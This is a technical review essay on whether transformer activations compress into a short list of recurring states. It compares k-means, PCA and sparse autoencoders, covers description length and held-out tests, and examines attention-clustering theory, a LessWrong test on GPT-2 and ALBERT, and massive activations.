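# Compressible regularities in transformer activations across tokens and layers

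## What a repeated state would be, and how compression tests for one

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next. Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token in the text. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that researchers still often use in experiments, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers.

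A layer does not compute the activation afresh. It adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream:

$$x_{t,\ell} = x_{t,\ell-1} + u_{t,\ell}$$

Here $x_{t,\ell}$ is the activation of the token at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $u_{t,\ell}$ is what that layer adds. The layer computes $u_{t,\ell}$ from $x_{t,\ell-1}$ and, through attention, from the activations of earlier tokens. One text yields a table with a row for each position and a column for each layer. For a 128-token text in GPT-2, the table has 1,536 cells containing about 1.2 million numbers in total, which is a lot for a paragraph of English. Much of the table is probably repetition, but there is disagreement about what kind.

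The strong claim is that a short list of states recurs all over the table. A state is a region of activation space in which one label can stand in for any member with little loss. Formally, there are $K$ vectors $c_1,\dots,c_K$, with $K$ far smaller than the number of cells, such that

$$x_{t,\ell} \approx c_{s(t,\ell)}$$

for nearly every position and layer, where $s(t,\ell)$ is the cell's label. The same list also has to work on texts that played no part in drawing it up. (A weaker version allows each layer its own list.) If this held, the table would shrink to a grid of labels, and a researcher could follow the model's computation as moves from state to state, roughly as one steps through a program.

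Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, built small networks in which something like this holds by design. They placed codebooks, which are lists of learned vectors, after the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of a transformer, so that only vectors from the lists could pass into the residual stream. They then trained it on digit strings generated by a machine with 100 states. Some codebook vectors came to mark a single state. For example, one was active on the 0 of 40 in strings such as 50-40-59. But this network had learned to work with the codebooks in place. When they trained only the codebooks and left a language model's own parameters unchanged, performance was significantly worse. Even with full training on the digit strings, allowing one vector per codebook at both the attention heads and the feed-forward blocks cut the share of valid moves between states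 from 96.8% to 63.7%. Training on text from a discrete source therefore does not guarantee activations that each fit one label, and the claim needs separate evidence for an ordinary model.

Activations would also be compressible under three rival accounts. On the subspace account, activations use only some of the available directions, say 50 out of 768, and vary continuously along those. On the sparse-feature account, each activation is a sum of a few features, each with its own strength. The features are directions from a dictionary of thousands, and they recur from token to token, while whole activations rarely do. On the manifold account, activations lie on continuous curved regions. For example, if a model tracks how far along a line of text the current token is, its activations might trace a curve and occupy every point on it. According to Delisle and Tan (*Massive Activations Confound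 Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026), Bhalla, Fel, Rager and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) are among those who have argued that some of a model's structure is hard to capture with sparse linear decomposition.

### K-means, PCA and sparse autoencoders

K-means encodes each activation as a single label. It starts from $K$ vectors and repeats two steps: assign every activation to its nearest vector, then move each vector to the average of its members (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006, *K-SVD*). Neither step can raise the total squared distance, so the procedure settles, but the result depends on the starting vectors. The compressed version of an activation is the centroid of its cluster. K-means returns $K$ clusters even from data that has none. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for example, sorts averaged activations of reasoning sentences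 from the model gpt-oss-20b into 12 clusters and treats them as representational states. These clusters agree only slightly with independent labels of each sentence's role in the reasoning, scoring 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) uses a method related to K-means. A learned encoder first maps each activation into another space, and the nearest codebook vector there determines its label.

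Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which activations vary most, PC1, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance orthogonal to those already found. It compresses an activation by keeping the coordinates along the first $r$ directions and dropping the rest. No other flat $r$-dimensional subspace gives a smaller squared error on the data used for fitting. PCA therefore represents each activation as $r$ real numbers, using the same $r$ directions for every token, and doesn't assign it a label.

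A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder computes strengths $f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$, and a decoder adds up the directions $w_i$ with those strengths:

$$\hat x = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

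Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat x$ towards $x$ while keeping most strengths at zero, either through a penalty or through a hard rule such as TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest strengths. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionary has 3,072 features, of which at most 64 can be active for any one token.

Aharon and colleagues describe K-means clustering as an extreme sparse representation, in which only one dictionary entry may appear and its coefficient must be one. Gain-shape vector quantization, a variant, lets the coefficient vary. Allowing several entries greatly increases the number of possible outputs. A codebook of 3,072 centroids has 3,072 possible outputs, while an SAE that picks 64 features out of 3,072 has about $10^{134}$ possible sets, before counting the features' strengths. Some methods fall between these two. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*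 (2025) uses a TopK SAE with a deliberately small dictionary and low $k$, which amounts to clustering by subspace.

### What the four accounts predict

| Activations are… | One-label code | PCA | SAE | Space between clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a short list of states | error drops until $K$ reaches the number of states, then levels off | $K$ states need at most $K-1$ directions | one active feature is nearly enough | nearly empty |
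| a flat subspace | needs exponentially more labels with each added direction | nearly exact once $r$ is large enough | no gain over PCA once $k$ matches the number of directions | filled |
| sparse sums of features | needs a label for every common combination | needs many directions | accurate with few active features | empty, except along directions of active features |
| curved regions | error keeps falling as $K$ grows | needs more directions than the region has dimensions | many features share one region | filled along the region, empty across it |

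A low error from a one-label code does not by itself show that activations have separate states. Suppose the activations fill a smooth region with $m$ dimensions. Halving the spacing between centroids cuts the squared error to a quarter but takes $2^m$ times as many centroids. On a curve, where $m=1$, this only requires doubling the number of centroids, $K$, so K-means does very well even though a curve has no separate states. For $m=10$, the same gain takes 1,024 times as many centroids. The way the error changes as $K$ grows is more informative. If there are real states, the plot of error against $K$ should bend where $K$ equals the number of states, because any further centroids only divide the remaining spread within each state.

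A single cluster label describes an activation worst when the activation is a sparse sum of features. If each activation is the sum of 64 independent, equally strong features, a centroid that represents one of them leaves about 63/64 of the variance unexplained.

Good PCA results do not distinguish repeated states from a continuous subspace either. PCA needs at most 11 directions to capture twelve states, whatever the size of the model, and the same is true of any continuous cloud in 11 dimensions. An SAE can use different features for each token, while ordinary PCA uses the same directions for all of them, so Delisle and Tan compare their SAEs with an adaptive version of PCA as well as the ordinary one.

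A gap between two activations is also ambiguous. If the activations have 64 features each and share none, their midpoint needs 128 features, so it should be unoccupied on the sparse-feature account. The midpoint between two points on a ring is also unoccupied. An empty midpoint therefore fits three of the four accounts, and a better test is whether any path of occupied points connects the two activations.

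### Reconstruction error and splice cost

The usual measure of error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar x\|^2}$$

Delisle and Tan take the mean $\bar x$ from the training data. A compressor that returned this mean for every activation would score 1, and a perfect one scores 0. Definitions differ between papers, and the difference can matter. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes variance explained as

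$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i-\hat x_i)}{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i)}$$

over the dimensions $i$. If every reconstruction is off by the same constant vector, the error has no variance and this formula gives a perfect score, whereas the FVU above counts the whole offset.

FVU weights each direction by its variance. Where a few tokens carry massive activations, very large values in a few dimensions, PC1 can hold most of the variance and settle the score almost alone. Delisle and Tan therefore also compute content FVU, the same ratio after removing PC1. With $v_1$ as the unit vector along PC1 and $P_\perp = I - v_1v_1^\top$, it is

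$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|P_\perp(x-\hat x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|P_\perp(x-\bar x)\|^2}$$

Variance is in any case only a stand-in for what the model uses. A direction with little variance may decide the next token, and one with a lot may do nothing. Splice cost measures this directly. One runs the model, replaces its activations at a layer with their compressed versions, lets the remaining layers finish, and records how much the prediction loss rises:

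$$\text{splice cost} = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(y \mid \hat x)] - \mathbb{E}[-\log p(y \mid x)]$$

where $y$ is the token that actually comes next. With natural logarithms, a splice cost of 0.1 raises the model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, by about 10.5%. For the strong claim a splice at one layer is not quite the right test. The claim covers the whole table, so a full test would splice at every layer at once, and errors that look harmless singly could then build up.

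### Description length

Neither score includes a charge for the size of the code. With enough centroids any data set compresses to zero error, so the question has to be how short a complete description of the activations can get. This is the minimum description length principle. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, give its rationale: the more regularity a model captures, the more succinct its description of the data. They worked on images, but their sum carries over:

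$$L = L(\text{codebook}) + L(\text{labels}) + L(\text{residual})$$

The residual is whatever the codebook and labels fail to reproduce. For K-means with $K$ centroids on $N$ activations of $d$ numbers each, the codebook takes $Kdb$ bits, where $b$ is the number of bits per codebook number, and the labels take at most $N\log_2 K$. With 4,096 centroids at 8 bits per number and a million GPT-2 activations, the codebook takes about 25 bits per activation and the label at most 12. The remaining bits encode the residual. For an SAE, the label has to specify which features are active and how strongly.

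Leaving out the codebook makes memorization look like structure. If each of five million activations has its own centroid, the FVU is zero and each label takes only a little over 22 bits, but the codebook is the whole data set. Leaving it out is still common. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, assume that the sender and receiver already share the SAE's parameters, so they don't count the bits needed to send them. That is reasonable for very large data sets, because the number of bits in the codes grows with the data while the number in the decoder does not, as Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) point out in *Interpretability as Compression*. The GPT-2 dictionary in their worked example has 25,000 features of 768 numbers each, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits a number. This adds 31 bits per token over five million tokens,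 but 1,536 bits per token over 100,000.

Counting active features, as Mencattini and colleagues do, similarly ignores the length of the labels, so one feature out of three thousand counts the same as one out of three million. Ayonrinde and colleagues bound the true description length at about $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$ bits, where $L_0$ is the number of active features, $D$ the size of the dictionary and $B$ the bits per strength. Their example SAE has 65 active features and 7 bits per strength, which gives 1,405 bits per token, against 5,376 for sending all 768 numbers at the same 7 bits. For the degenerate case of a dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token text, they give 13,993 bits. That figure seems to multiply two terms that their formula adds; the formula gives about 2,006. The SAE's description is still the shortest, but by a much smaller margin.

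The residual is the part most often left out of the total, and it can be the largest. The SAE in that example explained 93% of the variance, while sending the raw numbers loses nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair, and a rough calculation suggests by how much. If the error is Gaussian and spread evenly over the 768 dimensions, each halving of the FVU saves half a bit per dimension, or 384 bits per activation. Reducing the FVU from 1 to 0.07 then saves about 1,470 bits, barely more than the 1,405 bits the code uses. Real activations don't fit these assumptions, and a better code would need fewer bits, so the SAE may still compress the activations. But explaining 93% of the variance isn't enough to show that it does. Ramírez and Sapiro check that the total is shorter than a raw description of the data, which they treat as a basic sanity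 check.

The model may ignore most of the residual, in which case the residual need not be encoded exactly. A fair comparison would then fix a tolerance, in FVU or splice cost, and compare codebook and label bits at equal loss. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) comes close to this for GPT-2 Small by plotting bits per token against perplexity. At one point in the network, 150 bits per token were enough to match the perplexity of the uncompressed model, whose activations take 12,288 bits per token. The paper's bit counts include the transmitted codes but not the compressor's parameters.

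### The ladder of held-out tests

All these numbers mean little when they are measured on the data used to build the codebook. A good score on held-out data means more the more that data differs from the data used to build the codebook.

1. New tokens from the same documents. A compressor that fails here has memorized individual activations. Passing is easy, for reasons that follow below.
2. New documents from the same source. Centroids that served one article's names and subject are now useless, and the error they were hiding comes back.
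3. New kinds of text, such as program code or another language, after a fit on encyclopedia articles. The strong claim speaks of the model's states, and not of Wikipedia's, so it ought to survive this.
4. A new seed, that is, another random start for the compressor. Two codebooks can have the same error and share hardly an entry. Delisle and Tan count an SAE feature as shared if the other run contains a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Separate states should come back from any reasonable start, whereas K-means on a smooth curve can cut it in different places each time.
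5. Another model. The codebook itself cannot move from GPT-2 to a model with 4,096 numbers per activation. What can carry over is the grouping: do tokens that share a label in one model share one in the other?

A random split by token tests only the weakest form of generalization, and a large number of tokens does not help, because tokens from one document are not independent draws. They share a subject, an author and recurring names. Neighbouring activations also share most of their input. The activation at position 101 depends on the first 101 tokens, and the activation at position 100 depends on the first 100. If a random tenth of all tokens is held out, 99% of the held-out tokens inside a document have at least one immediate neighbour in the fitting set. A centroid fitted to one article's cluster of activations will score well on these tokens but be of no use for the next article.

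The dependence between tokens in the same document inflates confidence as well as scores. Suppose $n$ tokens come from documents of $m$ tokens each, and tokens in the same document have correlation $\rho$. By a standard formula from survey sampling, they estimate an average only as precisely as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent tokens would. With $m=128$ and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, five million tokens are equivalent to about 365,000 independent ones.

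The remedy is to split the data and compute uncertainty by document. Delisle and Tan rank features on WikiText articles from outside the SAE's training sample, validate on separate articles, and compute confidence intervals by resampling 75 whole articles 1,000 times. This reaches the second rung but not the third, because all the articles come from Wikipedia. If a codebook spans layers, the whole table of activations for a test document must be held out, across all tokens and layers. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) describes the residual stream as mixing and duplicating features across adjacent layers, so a codebook fitted on layer 6 of a document has already been fitted to features that also appear in layer 7.

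## Why tokens may cluster in theory, and whether they do in trained models

For each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of the transformed activations of the tokens in the text and adds it to that token's residual stream. Averages lie closer together than the things they average, so a deep stack of attention layers might gather tokens into a few groups regardless of what the model has learned. That would be a reason to expect discrete states in any transformer, not only in networks with built-in codebooks, like Tamkin and colleagues'.

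### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, turned this intuition into a model simple enough for proofs. The $n$ tokens of one text become particles, and depth becomes time. Transformers rescale activations at every layer, so the model gives every token length one and keeps only its direction. Each token is then a point on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. A real attention head has three learned matrices: the query and key matrices determine how much weight one token gives another, and the value matrix determines what the head copies between them. The model sets all three to the identity. Each token weights the others by how closely their directions match its own, and moves towards the weighted average:

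$$\dot x_i = P^{\perp}_{x_i}\sum_{j=1}^n A_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_k\rangle}}$$

Here $\dot x_i$ is the token's velocity, and $\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$ is the cosine of the angle between two tokens. $P^{\perp}_{x_i}$ removes the part of the pull that points along $x_i$, so the token stays on the sphere. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how selective attention is. At $\beta=0$ a token attends equally to all tokens, and at large $\beta$ it attends almost entirely to itself and its closest neighbours.

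Nothing in this equation pushes tokens apart. One can measure how far they have gathered with an energy,

$$E_\beta=\frac{1}{2\beta e^{\beta}n^2}\sum_{i,j}e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle},$$

which never falls along the motion and reaches its maximum when all tokens coincide. In three or more dimensions, the tokens do converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement, whatever the value of $\beta$. On a circle the known proofs cover only small or very large $\beta$.

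A model whose tokens had all converged would make the same prediction at every position, so the stage before full convergence is more useful. In simulations, tokens quickly gather into several clusters, which then merge in pairs over a much longer time. These long-lived intermediate arrangements are called metastable, and their clusters are the theory's candidates for states.

### Two tokens at a right angle

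Two tokens are enough to see why clusters can last. Let $\theta$ be the angle between them. The weight that each gives the other is

$$w=\frac{e^{\beta\cos\theta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{\beta\cos\theta}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(1-\cos\theta)}}.$$

Only the part of the second token that is perpendicular to the first can turn the first, and that part has length $\sin\theta$. The first token therefore turns at speed $w\sin\theta$. The second turns towards it equally fast, so the angle closes at

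$$-\dot\theta = 2\sin\theta\; w .$$

At 90 degrees, this rate is $2/(1+e^{\beta})$. For $\beta=1$, the angle closes at about 0.54 radians, or 31 degrees, per unit of time. For $\beta=9$, it closes at about 0.00025 radians per unit of time, roughly 2,200 times slower. If one layer counts as one unit of time, a 12-layer model at $\beta=9$ would bring the two tokens closer by less than a fifth of a degree. A right angle is a natural starting point because two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

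The weight grows as the angle closes, so a merger starts very slowly and finishes fast. Integrating the equation from 90 degrees down to 1 degree gives about 5 units of time for $\beta=1$ and about 470 for $\beta=9$. For $\beta=9$, the first ten degrees take about three quarters of that time. The energy stays near half its maximum for most of the merger and then jumps. More clusters produce more jumps, and *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) describes the resulting curve as a staircase, with a plateau for each set of clusters and a step for each merger.

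Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that the plateaus exist. Their theorem starts with every token inside one of several small caps on the sphere. If the caps are far enough apart for the given $\beta$, the tokens within each cap draw together until they almost coincide, and none of them leaves a slightly enlarged cap before

$$T \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{n}\,e^{(1-\alpha)\beta},$$

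where $\varepsilon$ is the height of a cap and $\alpha$ is the largest cosine between points in different enlarged caps. In their simulation of five tokens on a circle with $\beta=4$, two clusters had formed by about time 9 and held until about time 356.

The division by $n$ matters more than it may seem to, since many weak pulls add up. Take 512 tokens that are all perpendicular to one another. By symmetry every pair keeps the same cosine $c$, and for $\beta=9$ the equation of motion reduces to

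$$\dot c=\frac{2(1-c)(1+511c)}{e^{9(1-c)}+511}.$$

The cosine reaches 0.9 after about 33 units of time, compared with about 460 for two tokens at the same $\beta$. The 512 tokens also form no intermediate clusters, because each starts equally close to all the others. For 512 tokens in caps around perpendicular centres, the theorem's separation condition requires a $\beta$ of at least about 23, however small the caps. The guarantee therefore covers very selective attention and tokens that already start in groups. The condition is probably stricter than necessary. Geshkovski and colleagues (2024) note that large numbers of tokens scattered on a circle rarely satisfy it, yet simulations still show metastable clusters there.

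### What the theorem leaves out

A trained language model differs from the particle model in several ways that could create clusters or destroy them.

- **Learned weights.** The query, key and value matrices of a trained model are far from the identity, and in most models they change from layer to layer. A value matrix with negative eigenvalues can push tokens apart. Geshkovski and colleagues found that clustering looked qualitatively the same in simulations with random matrices. But according to *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026), self-attention can also show recurrent motion when the assumptions of one of that paper's theorems fail. The same paper points out that clusters can form without an energy that always rises.
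- **Feed-forward layers and multiple heads.** A feed-forward layer changes each token's activation separately, so it can separate two tokens that attention has brought together. Geshkovski and colleagues leave the mathematics of both components open.
- **Causal masking.** In GPT-2 and most current language models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) shows that the idealized model still ends in a single cluster under this restriction. In one simulation 200 tokens formed seven clusters by time 150, and these hardly moved until at least time 500.
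- **Finite depth.** Convergence is a statement about infinite time, and GPT-2 has between 12 and 48 layers, depending on its size.

The theorem also does not establish the strong claim about recurring states, because it concerns the tokens of one text, and where the clusters end up depends on where those tokens started. In the causal version, for example, the starting positions determine which tokens become cluster centres. Another text could have equally tight clusters in different places. A codebook fitted to the first text would then fail on the second, even if the particle model described a transformer perfectly.

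Geshkovski and colleagues offer some evidence from a trained model, ALBERT XLarge v2. ALBERT is a relative of BERT, an older kind of transformer in which every token can attend to the whole text. It applies the same layer repeatedly, which makes it the trained model closest to an equation that stays constant over time. They fed it one paragraph from Wikipedia and plotted the cosines between all pairs of tokens. More and more pairs approached a cosine of 1 over the 24 layers, and still more did when they ran the model for 48 layers. However, they tested only one paragraph, and a plot of cosines alone can't show whether the tokens form one cluster or several.

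### A test on GPT-2, ALBERT and BERT

*Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, reports a broader test on four sizes of GPT-2, two of ALBERT and two of BERT. The nine prompts were a pair of unrelated sentences totalling 23 tokens, seven passages of about 300 to 512 tokens, and a long row of full stops as a control. The passages included a Wikipedia paragraph on Charlotte Brontë, an English translation of the Iliad, a page of Camus in French, Python code and mathematical LaTeX. For comparison, the study also ran GPT-2 large and ALBERT base with random weights.

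It used three main measures of clustering at each layer:

1. The share of token pairs with a cosine above 0.9.
2. The effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the normalized singular values. It is near 1 when one direction dominates, and it equals the number of directions when the tokens use all of them equally.
3. The clusters that HDBSCAN finds. HDBSCAN is a method that looks for dense regions separated by sparser ones. Unlike K-means, it doesn't need to know the number of clusters beforehand, and it can leave a token unassigned. The study let a cluster contain as few as two tokens.

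The first two measures gave very different pictures for different models.

| Model | Pairs with cosine above 0.9 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, trained | up to 87–97% | about 1.6 |
| GPT-2 large, trained | about 1–16% (range shared with XL) | about 5–55 |
| GPT-2 large, untrained | about 75% | not given |
| ALBERT base, trained, 12 passes | about 0% | not given |
| ALBERT base, trained, extended depth | about 100% | about 1.4 on the Wikipedia paragraph |
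| ALBERT xlarge, trained, up to 48 passes | below 30% | above 55 |
| ALBERT base, untrained | 100% by about layer 3 | about 1.1–1.6 |

The untrained models collapsed faster. In untrained ALBERT, every pair was above 0.9 within about three layers on every prompt, while trained ALBERT base had barely begun to collapse after its usual 12 passes. Untrained GPT-2 large also had far more close pairs by the end than the trained version. The write-up concludes that clustering and collapse are the default behaviour of the architecture, and that training slows the collapse and keeps tokens in several groups.

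Most of the evidence for several groups comes from HDBSCAN. In untrained ALBERT, it found many small, short-lived clusters that soon merged into one. In the trained models, it found groups of related tokens that lasted over several layers. On the Wikipedia paragraph, trained ALBERT base produced about 287 clusters over 48 passes, counting each cluster once however long it lasted. The clusters lasted about five layers on average and 27 at most, and there were about 57 mergers. Five layers out of 48 is not especially long for a metastable state, though the later passes are beyond the depth the model was trained for.

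Contrary to the theory's prediction, the energy fell by more than 0.1% in at least one layer of every trained model, on every prompt and at every $\beta$ tested, although it rose overall. Untrained ALBERT behaved as predicted at $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, but in untrained GPT-2 large the energy fell in at least one layer on most prompts. Something besides attraction therefore affects the energy, and it need not come from training.

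One study measured whether attention splits tokens into groups that hardly attend to one another, using a number that is near zero when a network of connections almost falls into separate pieces. All the heads of trained GPT-2 scored low enough to count as cluster-forming, but so did all the heads of untrained GPT-2 large. The causal mask alone produces the low score, and the write-up withdraws the clustering claim for GPT-2. In ALBERT, which has no causal mask, only the trained model had low scores, so the separation there seems to be learned.

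The write-up also appears to be mistaken in concluding that a comparison of two ALBERT models refutes Theorem 6.1 in the original paper. ALBERT base, with 768 dimensions, collapsed after about 24 passes, while ALBERT xlarge, with 2,048, had not collapsed after 48. The write-up argues that the theorem predicts faster collapse in higher dimensions. But Geshkovski and colleagues describe the theorem as establishing eventual clustering in any dimension from three upwards. It does not predict which models collapse faster, and it assumes identity matrices anyway. The write-up instead attributes the speed of collapse to the value matrix's largest eigenvalue by absolute value. That fits the two ALBERT models, but the calculation leaves out the matrix that maps each head's output back into the residual stream.

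### High cosines without clusters

A large share of pairs above 0.9 need not mean that tokens have formed clusters. Suppose each activation is the sum of a vector $m$ that all tokens share and a part $z_i$ of its own:

$$x_i=m+z_i .$$

Let the $z_i$ have equal length and be perpendicular to $m$ and to one another. The cosine between any two activations is then

$$\cos(x_i,x_j)=\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2+\|z\|^2}.$$

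If the shared vector $m$ has nine times the energy (squared length) of the token-specific part, every pair of tokens has a cosine of exactly 0.9, even though the tokens are as spread out as they can be around $m$. Subtracting the mean activation lowers the cosines to about zero, and the apparent cluster disappears.

The study's published code computes the cosines, the energy and the distances for HDBSCAN from activations scaled to length one, without subtracting the average activation over tokens. Only the function that compares the geometry of consecutive layers subtracts that average. Layer normalization in GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT doesn't solve the problem, because it subtracts the average of the numbers within each activation.

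This matters most for the untrained models. Attention in untrained ALBERT is almost uniform, as the write-up points out, and uniform attention adds the same vector to every token. With an identity value matrix, one layer turns $x_i$ into $x_i+\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the mean. This doubles the mean but doesn't change the differences $x_i-\bar x$. Starting from 512 perpendicular tokens, seven such layers raise the cosine similarity of every pair above 0.9, although no two tokens have formed a group. The tokens have still collapsed in the sense of the theory, which measures directions from the origin. But this collapse doesn't go through intermediate clusters, and a later layer could undo it by subtracting one vector.

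If the tokens formed $k$ clusters of equal size and were close only within a cluster, about $1/k$ of all pairs would be above 0.9. In trained GPT-2 small, 87–97% of pairs are above 0.9, which is too many for several large clusters. That share would require a single group containing at least 93–98% of the tokens, or a strong shared vector. In GPT-2 large and XL, the share is 1–16%, which is consistent with anything from six to a hundred equal clusters, but equally consistent with no clusters and some pairs that happen to be close.

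The argument also weakens the study's reading of the falls in energy. If the shared vector's squared norm drops from nine times that of the token-specific part to four times, every cosine in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The energy falls as well, even though the tokens have not moved relative to one another once the mean is subtracted. Such a fall still contradicts the pure-attraction model, but it would not show that the layer is keeping separate clusters apart.

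HDBSCAN is less exposed to this problem because it looks for regions that are dense relative to their surroundings, and the shared vector in the example shrinks all distances by the same factor. Its weak point is the minimum cluster size of two, since close pairs are common even in noise. Among points scattered at random on a plane, about 62% are the nearest neighbour of their own nearest neighbour. HDBSCAN may not count every such pair as a cluster, but it would be worth running it on random points with the same overall spread before treating dozens of small clusters as states.

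The finding about untrained models therefore holds for raw cosines, and it shows that high cosines are not a sign of learned structure. It doesn't establish that the architecture produces separate clusters by default. The fact that the geometry persists from layer to layer isn't strong evidence for clusters either. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so activations with no clusters would also look much the same in consecutive layers whenever the additions are small.

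### Massive activations and the compression valley

Many models show another kind of compression, which the particle model can't describe because it gives every token's vector the same length. In the middle layers of a trained model, massive activations can make one token's vector far longer than the rest. This is usually the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sun and colleagues had found individual numbers in such activations a thousand to a million times larger than typical ones. The massive activations hardly depend on the rest of the text. Many attention heads also put most of their weight on the same token, which researchers call an attention sink.

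In the same layers, the activations of a text appear to shrink to very few directions. To measure this, one stacks the activations of the text's $T$ tokens into a matrix $X$ with one row per token. The matrix has singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, and the square of each is the energy along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy of the energy shares is

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}.$$

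It falls steeply after the early layers and recovers towards the end. The low stretch in between is the compression valley, which might suggest that the tokens share a small set of representations in those layers.

A single long activation is enough to produce the valley. Let the first token have squared norm $M=\|x_0\|^2$, and let the squared norms of all the others add up to $R$. The total energy is then $M+R$. The largest squared singular value is the most energy that any one direction can hold, so it is at least the energy along the direction of the first token, $v=x_0/\|x_0\|$:

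$$\sigma_1^2\;\ge\;\|Xv\|^2 = M+\sum_{i\neq 0}\langle x_i,v\rangle^2\;\ge\;M .$$

Dividing by the total gives

$$p_1\ge\frac{M}{M+R}.$$

If the first activation in a 512-token text has norm 100 and each of the others has norm 1, then $M=10{,}000$ and $R=511$, so one direction holds at least 95% of the energy. This is true whatever directions the other 511 activations have, even if they all coincide or are all perpendicular to one another. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a somewhat stronger bound, in which any alignment of the other activations with the first raises the share further.

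In the perpendicular case, the exponential of this entropy is about 1.6, as if the activations occupied fewer than two directions. The effective rank in the LessWrong test uses the singular values rather than their squares, and it is about 288 for the same 512 activations. The two definitions can therefore lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. The LessWrong figure of 1.6 for GPT-2 small is very low, even though it uses the definition that gives higher values. But those activations had not been scaled to equal length, so massive activations may contribute to the low figure.

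Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the first token's norm, the entropy and the attention sinks in Pythia 410M and 6.9B, LLaMA3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B, using about 7,500 school mathematics problems. The first token's norm jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers, and the entropy fell at the same point. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in norm and entropy had a correlation of −0.9. In Pythia 410M, the jump came at layer 5 for every input. Models of 70 to 120 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, but the paper tested them on only one problem. In Gemma 7B, the first token instead has a large norm from the start, and the model shrinks the norms of the other tokens, which also raises $M/R$.

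In Pythia 410M, the bound is nearly exact in the middle layers. On 100 ordinary texts, the largest squared singular value, the squared norm of the first token and the total energy of the text were almost equal, so the entropy in these layers measures little besides the first token.

The authors also tested whether the massive activation causes the compression by zeroing only the feed-forward layer's contribution to the first token at the layers where the massive activation appears. In LLaMA3 8B, doing this at the first layer kept the first token's norm within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms. The entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, the massive activation builds up over several layers. Removing one stage of this buildup reduced the compression, and removing all of them eliminated it. The attention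 sinks survived in Pythia 410M, so they can't depend on the massive activation in every model.

The paper gives the entropy in bits but plots normalized entropy, so it is hard to tell how much structure is left after the intervention. If 0.5 means half a bit, the activations still use only about 1.4 directions, and something else is compressing them strongly. If it means half of the maximum, the activations for a 512-token text use about 23. Either way, the experiment shows what causes the deepest part of the valley, but not how the remaining tokens are arranged.

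Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think the valley reflects more than the effect of one long vector. They propose that models mix information between tokens in roughly the first fifth of their depth, compress it in the middle, and refine it for prediction in the last 15%. In support, they show that simple classifiers trained on a model's activations work best at 25–75% of its depth, whereas next-token prediction keeps improving to the end. The bound holds for any arrangement of the other tokens, so it isn't evidence that middle layers discard detail these tasks don't need, though they may well do so. If anything, the classifier results are evidence against the text's other tokens having collapsed together, because activations must still differ between inputs for a classifier to work.

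The massive activation is one true example of a repeated state. Under causal masking, the first token can attend only to itself, so if every text begins with the same marker, that marker's activation at a given layer is identical in every text. A single codebook entry per layer reproduces it exactly, even in new documents. In the example with 512 tokens, a codebook with two entries, one for the first token and one for the average of the rest, would have an FVU of about 0.05, although the other 511 tokens are all perpendicular. To find out whether those tokens also have repeated states, one has to exclude the first token and subtract the mean of the others before looking for clusters.

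## How much of an unseen activation a compact code recovers

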